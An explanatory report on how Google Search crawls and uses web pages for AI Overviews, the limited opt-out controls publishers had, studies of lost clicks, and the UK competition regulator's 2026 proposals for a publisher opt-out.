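# Google's "huge engineering project" remark and the opt-out from AI Overviews

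## How Google Search uses web pages, and what site owners could block before 2026

On 11 February 2026, Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told publishers in London that letting them leave AI Overviews while staying in ordinary search was a "huge engineering project". AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries on Google's results page. Two weeks earlier, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had proposed making Google offer publishers this choice, and the difficulty of building it could affect how soon they got it.

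In the UK rules, "publisher" means anyone who makes content available on the web, from a national newspaper to a shop with a product page. Google Search includes AI Overviews, which usually appear above the ordinary links, and AI Mode, a conversational search that gives longer answers. The Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, is a separate product, and so is Vertex AI, the service through which Google sells developers access to its models. Google based its controls on this distinction, so a site owner who had kept an article out of Gemini had not kept it out of AI Overviews.

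### One article's route through Google

Suppose a newspaper in Leeds publishes an article on why local bus fares are going up. Google explains in its guide to how Search works that there is no central register of web pages. Its software therefore looks for new addresses by following links from pages it already knows, such as the newspaper's front page, or by reading a sitemap, a list of pages that the site owner submits. Googlebot, the company's main crawler, then fetches the article, a step called crawling. Google also runs any JavaScript on the page in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites load their text that way. The newspaper can block Googlebot with a rule in robots.txt, a text file that lists what crawlers may and may not fetch.

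Googlebot's single fetch of a page supplies Google's ordinary listings, the AI features in Search, products such as Gemini and the development of the models behind them, according to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), which set out the regulator's proposal. If Google used a separate crawler for each purpose, a publisher could block some of them. Because the crawler is shared, Google already holds a copy of the page before permitted uses can be separated from forbidden ones.

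The next stage is indexing, in which Google analyses the article's text, title and images and checks whether the page duplicates another. If forty papers carry the same agency story, Google groups the copies and picks the most representative one as the version it may show. It also records details such as the page's language and the country it concerns. Google stores the result in its index, a very large database, but does not index every page that Googlebot fetches.

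All this happens before a reader in Leeds searches for bus fares. When the reader does, Google looks in its index for matching pages and ranks them by relevance, which depends on hundreds of factors, including the reader's location, language and device. An ordinary listing has a title, a link and usually a snippet, a few lines of preview text that help the reader decide whether to click.

At the same moment, Google's systems assess whether an AI Overview would add anything to the ordinary results, and often they don't produce one. If they do, the article may enter it through grounding, which means retrieving web pages when someone asks a question and basing the AI answer on them. Google's current guide for site owners also calls this "retrieval-augmented generation". According to the guide, the core ranking systems fetch relevant, up-to-date pages from the Search index, other systems review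 the specific information in those pages, and the model writes a response with links to pages that support it. The model can also run related searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it might search separately for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The Leeds article could therefore be used to answer a question that it would not have ranked for by itself.

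An AI Overview and the list of links beneath it come from the same index and ranking systems, so a page missing from the index cannot appear in either.

In training, Google adjusts a model's internal parameters using large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task, such as writing search answers. Both happen before the reader asks a question. Grounding starts afresh with each query, so a page that Google stops retrieving drops out of later answers. Training, by contrast, leaves no separate copy of an article inside the model that an engineer could find and delete. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 2026), records that Google told the regulator removing content already added to its Search AI models would not be feasible. An opt-out from training can therefore only keep content out of future training.

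### noindex, nosnippet and Google-Extended

Before 2026 a site owner who let Googlebot in had three main ways to limit what Google did with the copy.

The bluntest control was noindex, a tag in a page's code that keeps the page out of search results altogether. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* define it as a page-level rule, though an owner can also send it from the web server as a header to cover a whole site, or every PDF file on it. Noindex kept an article out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, but it also removed the ordinary listing and every visit that came through it, so few news publishers would use it on articles they wanted people to read. For the news and press publishers whose data the CMA analysed, Google Search (including Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles) supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources together.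 One publisher projected internally that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscription revenue.

The second control, nosnippet, came closest to what publishers were asking for. It is also a page-level tag that an owner can apply more widely through the server. It removes the preview text and any video preview from search results, but the link stays and a still thumbnail may remain. Google also stops using the page as a "direct input" for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The company added AI Mode to the tag's definition in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google adds AI Mode to robots meta tag documentation* (2025).

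Site owners could also use finer versions of the same tool. The max-snippet setting limits how many characters Google may show and how much it may feed to an AI answer. The limit does not apply if the publisher has separately granted permission, for instance in a licence agreement. The data-nosnippet setting lets an owner withhold individual passages. The Leeds newspaper could have used it to withhold the three paragraphs with its exclusive figures and leave the rest available. But any text it withheld from the AI answer would also have been withheld from the preview under its own headline.

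It is hard to say how much that preview is worth, and the only public figure comes from Google. In a February 2019 blog post calling for changes to the EU copyright directive, the company reported research in which showing less detail from publishers' pages cut traffic to them by 45%. The CMA cites this finding as evidence on nosnippet because the tag reduces the display in broadly the same way. It also thought the tag was likely to harm a page's ranking.

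The 45% figure predates AI features in Search. The readers in Google's research chose among links with no written answer above them, so the loss on a 2025 results page could be larger or smaller. Google also had a reason to publicise a big number, because it was arguing at the time that previews are good for publishers. By 2026 the number was inconvenient for Google, since it suggested that the main way of staying out of AI Overviews without leaving Search could reduce a site's traffic from Google by nearly half.

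Both tags work only if Googlebot can fetch the page and read them. If an owner adds nosnippet to a page but also blocks that page in robots.txt, the tag has no effect. A tag added after publication also has to wait for Google to recrawl the page, which Google warned in *AI features and your website* could take anywhere from several days to several months. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Google had withdrawn that guide by December 2026. A newspaper can put the tag on a new article from the start, but if it decides a day later to keep the article out of AI answers, the tag may take effect only after most readers have visited.

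The third control, Google-Extended, is a name that site owners can address in robots.txt. Google announced it on 28 September 2023. It is not a crawler. According to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), Googlebot still fetches the pages, and Google applies the rule to the copies afterwards. The rule stops Google from using the content to train future Gemini models for the Gemini app and Vertex AI, or to ground answers in those products. Owners can apply it to a whole site or to chosen paths. The example in Google's list of crawlers blocks an archive directory but leaves one address inside it open.

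Google says it does not use Google-Extended to decide whether to include a page in search or where to rank it. Even so, fewer news sites blocked Google-Extended than GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. Rijo reports that in December 2025 the software vendor BuzzStream found the shares to be 46% and 62% among 100 leading UK and US news sites. Rijo also cites work by Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of Wharton, who found that news publishers lost about 7% of weekly visits within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers. Google-Extended was only one item in the set they studied, so the result does not show that blocking it alone reduces traffic.

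Part of the hesitation may have come from confusion about what Google-Extended did. Publishers told the CMA that they were unsure of its scope, and the CMA also found it unclear whether it covered other AI-generated content outside Search. It was clearer that Google-Extended did not affect AI Overviews. Google's definition also did not cover fine-tuning the models that write them, and none of the three controls offered a stated opt-out from that use.

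### The missing combination

The table shows how each of the three controls affects the uses a publisher might want to allow or refuse. "No stated effect" means Google's definition of the control does not cover the use.

| Control | Ordinary link | Preview text | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Grounding in the Gemini app | Gemini training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noindex | Removed | Removed | Blocked | Blocked in effect, since the page is not in the index | No stated effect |
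| nosnippet | Kept | Removed | Blocked | No stated effect | No stated effect |
| Google-Extended | Kept | Kept | Not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

No row has "kept, kept, blocked" in the first three columns. Publishers wanted that combination, and Google began to offer it in June 2026 through a new setting in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features* had reported in January that none of the existing controls cleanly separated AI features from traditional results.

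In a guide it later withdrew, Google justified the arrangement by saying that "AI is built into Search and integral to how Search functions." It concluded that the robots.txt rules for Googlebot were the proper control over crawling for Search, including its AI features. The description is partly accurate, since AI Overviews draw on the ordinary index and ranking, but it does not follow that publishers must give a single permission for both ordinary results and AI answers. Google's nosnippet rule already kept a page in ordinary results and out of AI answers, although it also removed the page's preview.

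In autumn 2024, the Financial Times told a House of Lords committee studying the future of news that a publisher could not stop Google from using its work to ground AI answers without leaving Google Search entirely. In Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024), Katie O'Donovan, a director of government affairs at the company, called this inaccurate. O'Donovan wrote that Google-Extended kept content out of grounding in Gemini and Vertex AI without affecting a site's place in Search, and that the existing limits on preview text also applied to AI Overviews. Google was right about Gemini and Vertex AI, and the newspaper had overstated its case, since nosnippet would have left its links in Search. But O'Donovan offered the Financial Times no way to keep its articles out of AI Overviews and still have a normal search listing.

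## 2024 and 2025: AI Overviews arrive without a separate opt-out

Google had discussed such an offer about six months before O'Donovan's letter. In April 2024, one of its product managers set out six possible levels of publisher control over AI in Search, including an opt-out from grounding. Google added no new control, and in May it launched AI Overviews across the United States.

Google showed AI Overviews in ordinary search results without users asking for them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) dates the US announcement to 15 May 2024 and the start of the default rollout in the European Union to early 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that the feature spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025, and that Google said in July 2025 it reached more than 2 billion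 people. Digiday reported that AI Mode reached the UK on 28 July 2025. Neither product had its own opt-out control, so publishers could only use noindex and nosnippet.

### Chetna Bindra's six options

The April 2024 proposals became public in May 2025, during the US government's antitrust case against Google. A federal judge had ruled the previous August that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the court was considering remedies. Chetna Bindra, a director of product management at Google, had prepared the proposals as slides. *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2025) described them in the trade publication Press Gazette on 12 May. On one slide, Bindra asked how granular publishers' controls on Search should be and listed six answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) reproduced the wording of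 the answers, which uses Google's earlier name for AI Overviews, the Search Generative Experience (SGE).

| Option | What a publisher could have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use the existing controls, which would not change, or leave the index |
| 2 | Use nosnippet, which Google would now describe as limiting grounding as well as display |
| 3 | Keep chosen sections of a page out of indexing, training and display |
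| 4 | Keep content out of "answer-forward features" without losing ordinary snippets or ranking |
| 5 | Keep content from appearing in SGE features, while Google could still train on it |
| 6 | Keep content out of grounding for SGE |

Option 6 was the control the Financial Times said it lacked that autumn. Option 5 would have stopped the newspaper's articles from appearing in AI Overviews, though its wording does not rule out Google drawing on them without showing them.

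Bindra labelled option 6 a "hard red line". Tobitt reports that option 1, changing nothing, was labelled "likely unstable", presumably because publishers or regulators would not have tolerated it for long. Search Engine Roundtable applied that label to option 2, but said this might be wrong. Tobitt's reading makes more sense, because Bindra recommended option 2, "no new controls BUT reposition publicly".

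Bindra advised Google to "silently update" its position with "no public announcement". Staff could explain that nosnippet did more than control display, but they should not tell publishers that it opted them out of training or grounding. Bindra advised avoiding the word "grounding" because grounding was "evolving into a space for monetisation". In the slide text that Tobitt quotes, Bindra uses this phrase only to explain what staff should not say, although Tobitt's article presents it as Google's reason for refusing the opt-out. The phrase does suggest that Google saw grounding as a way to make money, and publishers did too. Brooke Hartley Moy, who runs Infactory, an AI startup that works with publishers, told Bloomberg that by ruling out a grounding opt-out, Google had taken away one of publishers' main bargaining chips.

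Google's answer appears in NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a syndicated copy of the Bloomberg article. A spokesperson called the slides "an early-stage list of options in an evolving space" and said they did not reflect feasibility or decisions. The point about feasibility is fair, since a manager can put an idea on a slide before any engineer has looked at it. The claim about decisions is weaker because, Tobitt reports, by November 2024 Google was advising publishers who wanted to stay out of AI Overviews to use nosnippet, as Bindra had recommended.

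The US Justice Department wanted publishers to be able to opt out of AI training for each model, and out of each AI product separately. On 6 May 2025 Liz Reid, Google's head of search, testified that this would not work because several AI features on a results page share a model. If publishers could join one feature and refuse another, she said, every feature would need its own model, more chips to run it and more work to keep answers fast. Bloomberg also reported that Google had concluded in the document that giving publishers a choice would make training its search models too complicated.

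Both arguments are strongest for training, since Google cannot keep what a model has learned out of one feature while using it in another. They are weaker for grounding, because the same model can write answers from whichever pages it receives, and Google already kept nosnippet pages out of AI Overviews. So Reid's testimony is a reasonable objection to the Justice Department's scheme, but it doesn't explain why Google rejected option 5, which did not affect training.

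Bindra's phrase "red line" reads more naturally as a refusal than as an engineering judgement. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online creators, told Bloomberg that Google "knew there was a range of options" and had picked the most protective one. That is nearly right, although option 1 would have given publishers even less. The slides are good evidence that Google treated publisher control as a policy choice in 2024, but poor evidence of how hard options 5 and 6 would have been to build, since Bindra's wording includes no estimate of the work.

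Publishers could not fully opt out of AI training either. During the same hearings, a government lawyer asked Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, whether Google's search division could train Gemini on data that publishers had withheld from AI training. "Correct – for use in search," Collins replied.

### How AI Overviews affect clicks

Publishers' main complaint was that readers who got an answer from Google no longer visited the sites the answer came from. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, was the best-known early test of this. In March 2025, 900 American adults let Pew record their browsing. Pew reran their 68,879 different Google searches in April, and 12,593 of them, or 18%, produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a link inside the summary on 1%. On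 pages without one, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

Google doesn't show AI Overviews at random, which complicates this comparison. In Pew's data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced one, against 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a bank probably wants to visit the bank's site and will click, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may read the answer off the results page whether or not an AI wrote it. Some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates would therefore exist without AI Overviews.

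In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data for Pew using a statistical model that accounted for query length, whether the query was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each panellist tended to click. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an AI Overview was present, with a slightly smaller drop for longer queries. However, the three query features show only a little about what the person wanted, and the researchers say they cannot make causal claims.

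Pew also had to infer what its panellists saw, because it collected the results pages weeks after the original searches. If it put some searches in the wrong group, the errors would probably have made the gap look smaller than it was. Google instead dismissed the work as based on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported. Outsiders can't check whether the queryset was skewed, because only Google knows the full mix of searches.

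Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided the problem of selection by running a randomized experiment. They recruited 1,065 American users of desktop Chrome and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 randomly chosen people. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

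PPC Land reports the study's figures as revised in June. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who could see it made an average of 0.37 clicks per search to outside websites, not counting adverts. People whose extension hid it made 0.62, so the summaries cut these clicks by 39.8%. On searches that triggered no AI Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

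Agarwal and Sen found almost all of the effect on pages where the AI Overview appeared at the very top, which happened more than 87% of the time. Removing it from that position raised clicks by 88%, and the first ordinary result gained the most. Removing it from lower on the page made no measurable difference. But Google decides where each summary goes, so the searches where it placed them lower may be of a different kind.

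Reid argued in 2025 that visits from pages with AI Overviews were "higher-quality clicks", from people who stay longer. In their experiment, Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how long people spent on the sites they reached, how often they left within ten seconds or how often they pressed the back button. Google also argues that AI Overviews make people search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search, but the number of searches did not change over the two weeks of the experiment.

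About 41% of searches in the sample triggered an AI Overview, so the loss across all searches was smaller than 39.8%. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a loss of 0.25 clicks on 41% of searches comes to about 0.10 clicks per search overall. The control group averaged 0.53 clicks per search and would have made about 0.63 without the summaries, so AI Overviews removed roughly a sixth of its clicks to outside sites.

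That share depends heavily on what people search for. When Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in spring 2026, only 13.7% produced an AI Overview, but the share was 64.7% among queries phrased as questions. A site that explains things is more exposed than one whose readers search for it by name. The experiment also left out phones, and its participants were paid volunteers from an online research panel. It removed the whole AI Overview, which no publisher can do by withdrawing its own articles.

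Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Wikipedia to look for the effect outside an experiment. Google made AI Overviews a default part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. The researchers compared monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and did the same with a similar number of French ones. An event that made people everywhere curious about a subject should have raised visits in both languages. After May 2024, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month.

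These figures come from the October 2026 revision. Xu and colleagues, citing an earlier version, give a fall of about 15%, so the estimate has been sensitive to the method. It also averages in many readers who never saw an AI Overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and some visits come from other search engines. The loss on searches that did show a summary was probably larger. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI Overviews from anything else that changed for English-speaking readers in the same months, such as a faster move to chatbots.

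AI Overviews may not hurt every site. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) studied Reddit, which has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is one of the sites that AI Overviews cite most. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report that the study found more comments and commenters after the summaries arrived. Comments don't measure visits, but the result suggests that a site may gain if AI Overviews make it more visible than ordinary results did.

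### Falling referrals and Google's reply

News publishers tend to base their arguments on their own visitor counts. The most quoted figures come from Chartbeat, an analytics company whose software publishers install to see where their readers come from. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide had fallen by a third in the year to November 2025. Visits from the Discover feed fell by 21%.

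The size of the fall depends partly on the starting month. Chartbeat's data showed that search referrals had fallen only 21% since May 2023, so they must have risen before they dropped. The US presidential election made demand for news unusually high in November 2024, but that can't explain the whole fall, because Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports a 34% drop in page views from Google Search between December 2024 and December 2025.

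Chartbeat's figures are good evidence that its clients lost readers from Google, but much weaker evidence of why, since the company counts arrivals at a site and can't see which results pages showed an AI Overview. Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google also made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024, three months after AI Overviews launched in the United States. Direct visits to news sites, by people who type in the address or use a bookmark, had been falling before AI Overviews, while visits from search had held broadly steady. After May 2024 both fell. The timing fits the publishers' complaint, but it would also fit a ranking change combined with declining interest in news.

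If AI Overviews remove about a sixth of clicks overall, as the experiment suggests, and some of that loss had already happened by late 2024, they would not by themselves cause a further fall of a third in one year. News sites may have been hit harder than the average website, and AI Mode arrived during the year, but it still seems unlikely that AI Overviews account for the whole decline.

Google could also point to Chartbeat's own data, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported in August 2025. The data showed that Google's traffic to news publishers, including Discover, had been stable for several years. But Discover had grown to about two-thirds of Google's traffic to news organisations, PPC Land reported. Because Discover's readers haven't searched for anything, its growth could have hidden a fall in visits from search, at least until Discover itself declined.

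The UK's Professional Publishers Association, whose members include Condé Nast and Future, told the CMA that many brands' click rates had fallen by 10% to 25% in a year even where their rankings were stable, Digiday reported. This makes it less likely that ranking changes caused the drop. But the association collected the figures to support its case, and publishers whose click rates had held steady had less reason to send theirs.

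Arun Venkataraman, who leads Google's research partnerships with the news industry, gave the company's reply in London on 12 February 2026, the day after Connal spoke about the opt-out. *Google promises 'more focused deals' with news publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) covers both events. Venkataraman said that, according to Google's internal data, "overall traffic referrals from search have actually not decreased", but the visits were going to "more disparate" sources. He said that charts like Chartbeat's tracked a limited number of publishers or a particular market, and that some of the missing traffic might be going to emerging news sources.

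Venkataraman and Chartbeat could both be right, because they count different things. Google can count its clicks to every site on the web, including shops, forums and newsletters that no news analytics company follows. If established newspapers lost a third of their search visitors and thousands of other sites gained them, Google's total would stay level. Xu and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. But links in AI Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment, according to Agarwal and Sen's later summary of their work, so those links are unlikely to have moved much traffic from one group of publishers to another.

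Chartbeat's breakdown by publisher size also fits badly with his account. If readers were moving from big newspapers to smaller and newer outlets, the small publishers in the data should have done better than the large ones, but Axios reported that they did worst. However, the data covers only Chartbeat's clients, which may well not include a one-person newsletter that is gaining readers.

Even a steady total of clicks from Google to other sites would not show that AI Overviews are harmless, because the total might have grown without them, for instance if more people were searching. Only a comparison between people who see the summaries and people who don't can measure their effect. Agarwal and Sen made that comparison and found a large loss, but they could not test Venkataraman's claim about where the remaining visits go across the whole web.

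Google could, since it records clicks to every site. Venkataraman gave no figures in the remarks that Tobitt reported. The CMA has seen some of Google's internal data on the related question of how much traffic publishers lose when their previews disappear, but it redacted the finding from its January 2026 consultation.

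## January 2026: the UK regulator's proposals for publisher controls

The CMA redacted a more important number from the same document, the size of the fall in clicks that Google measured in its own randomised experiment on AI Overviews. The CMA reports that clicks to publishers' sites fell when Google showed a summary on searches that qualified for one. Publishers therefore lacked a figure that both Google and the CMA had when the CMA proposed new rules for Google on 28 January 2026.

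### Rules for a single company

The CMA acted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it write rules for one technology company without first proving that the company broke the law. Before doing so, it must give the company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. The activity must be linked to the UK, and the company must hold both "substantial and entrenched market power" and "a position of strategic significance" in it. The company's turnover must also exceed £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, according to the CMA's introduction to the proposals, *Google's general search services* (2026).

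This part of the Act came into force on 1 January 2025, and the CMA opened an investigation into Google's search business two weeks later. The CMA (2025) announced on 10 October that it had designated Google. It found that Google had held more than 90% of the UK market among traditional search engines for at least 15 years. It expected Google's strong position to last at least five more years, partly because Google pays Apple to make it the default search engine on Apple's devices. AI assistants were a growing threat to Google, but the CMA could not tell whether the threat would last. The designation covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Discover feed. It excludes the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep that under review.

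Designation allowed the CMA to set conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how the company behaves in the designated activity, but it imposed no duties by itself. Each requirement must serve at least one of three objectives: fair dealing, open choice between providers, or trust and transparency. The CMA based its publisher rule on fair dealing and on trust and transparency.

A conduct requirement must also be one of the types the Act lists. For the opt-out, the CMA chose the type that stops a company from making users of one of its products use another alongside it. On this reading, a newspaper is a user of Google Search, and Google's AI services are other products it must accept to keep its place in the ordinary results.

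The CMA designs such a rule in three steps. It first states the aim, meaning the problem and what the rule should achieve. It then looks for a design that would be effective. Finally it checks that the design is proportionate, which means that it:

- achieves its aim
- is no more onerous than it needs to be
- is the least onerous of any equally effective options
- does not cause disadvantages out of proportion to the aim.

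The CMA compared equally effective options for the publisher rule and provisionally rejected separate crawlers for search and AI because it considered them a more onerous way to give publishers the same choice.

### The CMA's case against the existing controls

The CMA's argument starts from publishers' dependence on Google. It found that Google supplied 37% of online referrals, based on 13 responses from unnamed news and press publishers to its information requests. About 28 percentage points came from Search and 9 from Discover. The CMA says this was more than all other third-party sources combined, so the total must include visits that no third party sent, such as those from readers who typed in a newspaper's address. Google therefore supplied over a third of all visits to these publishers and more than half of those sent by third parties.

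Thirteen responses are a small sample for a rule that also covers shops, forums and recipe sites, which may depend on Google more or less than newspapers do. But the argument does not depend on a precise figure, because a newspaper that would lose even a fifth of its visits cannot realistically block Googlebot. Once Googlebot has copied an article, Google can use it for AI as well as for search. The CMA concluded that this limited publishers' ability to make money from their work and gave Google material for AI answers "in a way that its competitors cannot match".

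The Leeds newspaper can block OpenAI's crawler without risking its place in Google's results. It could also refuse Gemini through Google-Extended, but the CMA found that some publishers did not trust that control enough to use it freely. The competition argument is therefore stronger for AI Overviews, which publishers had no clean way to refuse, than for Gemini.

Publishers also could not see how their work performed in AI answers. Search Console reports a site's clicks, its impressions (how many times a link to it appeared) and its click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions). In January 2026 it combined the figures for AI features with all the others. The Leeds newspaper could count the clicks that its bus fares article received from Google, but not how often the article had appeared in an AI Overview or how many readers had come from there. Google's terms of service forbid collecting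 results pages automatically, so the newspaper could not find out that way either. Without such data, publishers could not test Google's claim that AI Overviews send them better visitors, and a publisher with an opt-out would have to guess whether to use it.

The CMA's last complaint was about attribution, the naming and linking of sources in an AI answer. Its evidence came mostly from publishers. One said that Google credited it only sporadically and inconsistently, with links that were easy to miss. Iconic Media, a local news publisher, said it could not check by hand how AI answers used its articles, and asked for alerts and a quick way to correct mistakes. But according to Google's data, the click-through rate on links inside AI Overviews more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2025. The CMA thought this might be partly due to changes in how Google displayed its sources.

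The CMA accepted that no model could avoid all mistakes. It was concerned that Google had too little reason to improve, because a publisher unhappy with how Google credited it could not withdraw its articles without losing search traffic. An opt-out would give Google more reason, but only if enough publishers were willing to use it. The CMA doubted that the threat of withdrawal would be enough alone, so it proposed a separate duty on attribution.

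### What the draft rule required

The draft defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web to people in the UK who use Google Search. A French newspaper or an American blog would therefore qualify if readers in the UK could find it through Google.

The designation did not include Gemini, but the draft rule could still apply to it because the rule covered content that Google collects for search, including when Google uses that content elsewhere. The duties were lighter outside Search, as the table shows.

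| | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini app and Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out from grounding | New control | Google-Extended, with a clearer scope |
| Opt-out from training | Fine-tuning left out | Google-Extended, with a clearer scope |
| Opt-out for single pages | Expected | Not expected |
| Data on impressions and clicks | Required | Not required |
| Duty to attribute sources | Required | Not required |

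The CMA did not propose the last two duties for Gemini because it expected competition from other AI assistants to push Google into providing data and credit there, but it saw no such pressure in Search.

The CMA expected Google's new control to let publishers opt out by directory and by page. A directory is a section of a site, such as its sports pages, and opting out the top directory covers the whole site. Page-level control would let the Leeds newspaper withhold an investigation that readers might pay for, or an article that Google had summarised wrongly, and leave its match reports in. But the binding text required only "effective controls". The directory and page levels were in the CMA's interpretative notes, which Google could depart from if it showed that another approach met the rule.

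A publisher that opted out would keep its ordinary listing. Google could not use ranking signals designed to demote opted-out pages, and it could not display those pages differently, so they would keep the preview text that nosnippet removes.

The ban on displaying opted-out sites differently is easy to check, because anyone can look at a results page. The ban on ranking penalties is harder to enforce because it depends on Google's purpose. The CMA accepted that Google might be unable to prevent every "second order" effect of an opt-out on its ranking system. A site that fell in the results after opting out would struggle to show from outside whether Google had intended the drop.

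The proposals would also stop Google from getting round an opt-out by acquiring the content elsewhere, for instance by paying another company to crawl the site. Google could still take the same articles from open-source datasets whose creators had obtained them legally. Because AI features change quickly, the CMA wanted Google to define the controls by what a service does rather than by product name, so that an opt-out would cover new features as Google released them.

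The data duty covered impressions, clicks and click-through rates, reported separately from those for ordinary search results. It also covered some way for publishers to judge the quality of the clicks. Several publishers wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google objected that individual features would change over time, and the CMA provisionally agreed that combined figures were enough. But a publisher might do well from one feature and badly from the other, and combined figures would not show this.

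On attribution, Google would have to take "reasonable steps" to credit sources accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach any page that contributed significantly to an answer. It would also have to publish how it does this and how it measures the factual accuracy of its answers. The standard was loose because the CMA said it would also consider design, user experience and the diversity of sources. The CMA proposed no formal complaints process, because complaints could come from publishers across a large part of Google's index and because AI answers vary so much that individual errors are hard to reproduce.

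The CMA proposed that the rule take effect within six months of being imposed, and that Google submit a compliance plan within the first month. An independent auditor would then test the controls, including by trying to make opted-out content appear in AI answers. Google would report on its compliance every six months.

### Why the draft left out fine-tuning

Google derives the models behind AI Overviews from its Gemini family and can then fine-tune them for search. None of the existing publisher controls covered this fine-tuning. Several publishers told the CMA that they objected to Google training or fine-tuning its models on their work, but the CMA's draft offered them no opt-out from fine-tuning inside Search. Much of the gap in the controls that Eli Collins had confirmed in court in 2025 therefore remained.

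Google had given the CMA two main arguments. The first was that fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what to tell readers, so it does not produce a substitute for anyone's website. The second was that Search uses fine-tuned models to interpret queries and rank pages as well as to write answers. If a publisher withheld its pages from fine-tuning, Google might rank them less accurately, and separating generative models from ranking models would probably mean maintaining duplicates.

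The CMA provisionally accepted that grounding was the use that mattered, because AI Overviews follow the retrieved pages closely. That is reasonable if the aim is to protect publishers' traffic, since a model that had seen last week's article on bus fares only during fine-tuning would be a poor source for its contents. But some publishers wanted to decide whether Google could use their work to build its products, and perhaps to charge for it. Google's first argument does not address that concern. The final rule in June did cover fine-tuning, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction CMA decision on digital markets* (2026).

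### The estimated benefits

To show that the rule was proportionate, the CMA roughly estimated what it might be worth. It put the online revenue of UK web publishers at between £3.5 billion and £9 billion a year. The lower figure is double publishers' income from one type of display advertising, to allow for subscriptions and other revenue. The higher figure is double news publishers' digital advertising income, scaled up on the assumption that news accounts for about 13% of the relevant time people spend online. The CMA then assumed that the rule would support 0.2% of this revenue, or between £6 million and £17 million a year after discounting.

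The 0.2% is an assumption, not a forecast. The CMA calculated that publishers would reach it if the rule supported about 0.7% of their traffic from Google Search. On Agarwal and Sen's American figures, that is about one in 25 of the clicks that AI Overviews remove. A publisher that opts out may not recover even that many, because opting out removes its article from the summary but leaves the summary on the page.

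The CMA attributed more than four-fifths of the estimated benefit to readers. It started from an academic estimate that people in the UK get between £33 billion and £121 billion a year of value from online content beyond what they pay for it. It kept about 29% of this, the share of online time spent outside the 12 largest platforms, and adjusted for inflation. It again assumed that the rule would support 0.2% of this value, which gave a benefit of between £26 million and £94 million a year. This assumes that readers would have no substitute for the supported content. Someone who loses one recipe site can usually find another, so the true loss would probably be smaller.

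The two parts totalled between £32 million and £111 million a year, while the CMA put Google's direct costs at no more than £40 million. At the bottom of the range, the rule would have to support 0.25% of revenue and content, rather than 0.2%, to cover the highest cost. The CMA considered its estimate cautious because it left out any gains from stronger competition or a better-informed public. Those gains could be large, but the CMA did not quantify them. On these figures, a small effect could justify the rule, but they are not evidence that the rule would have that effect.

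### Payment left for later

The draft did not require Google to pay publishers. The CMA acknowledged that the rule would not solve all their problems, but called it an "important precondition" for negotiating reasonable terms. It reasoned that a publisher able to withhold its articles has something to bargain with, and one publisher told it that withholding consent was its main leverage. In a blog post on the day of the proposals, *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see how the first measures worked before deciding whether to act on payment terms.

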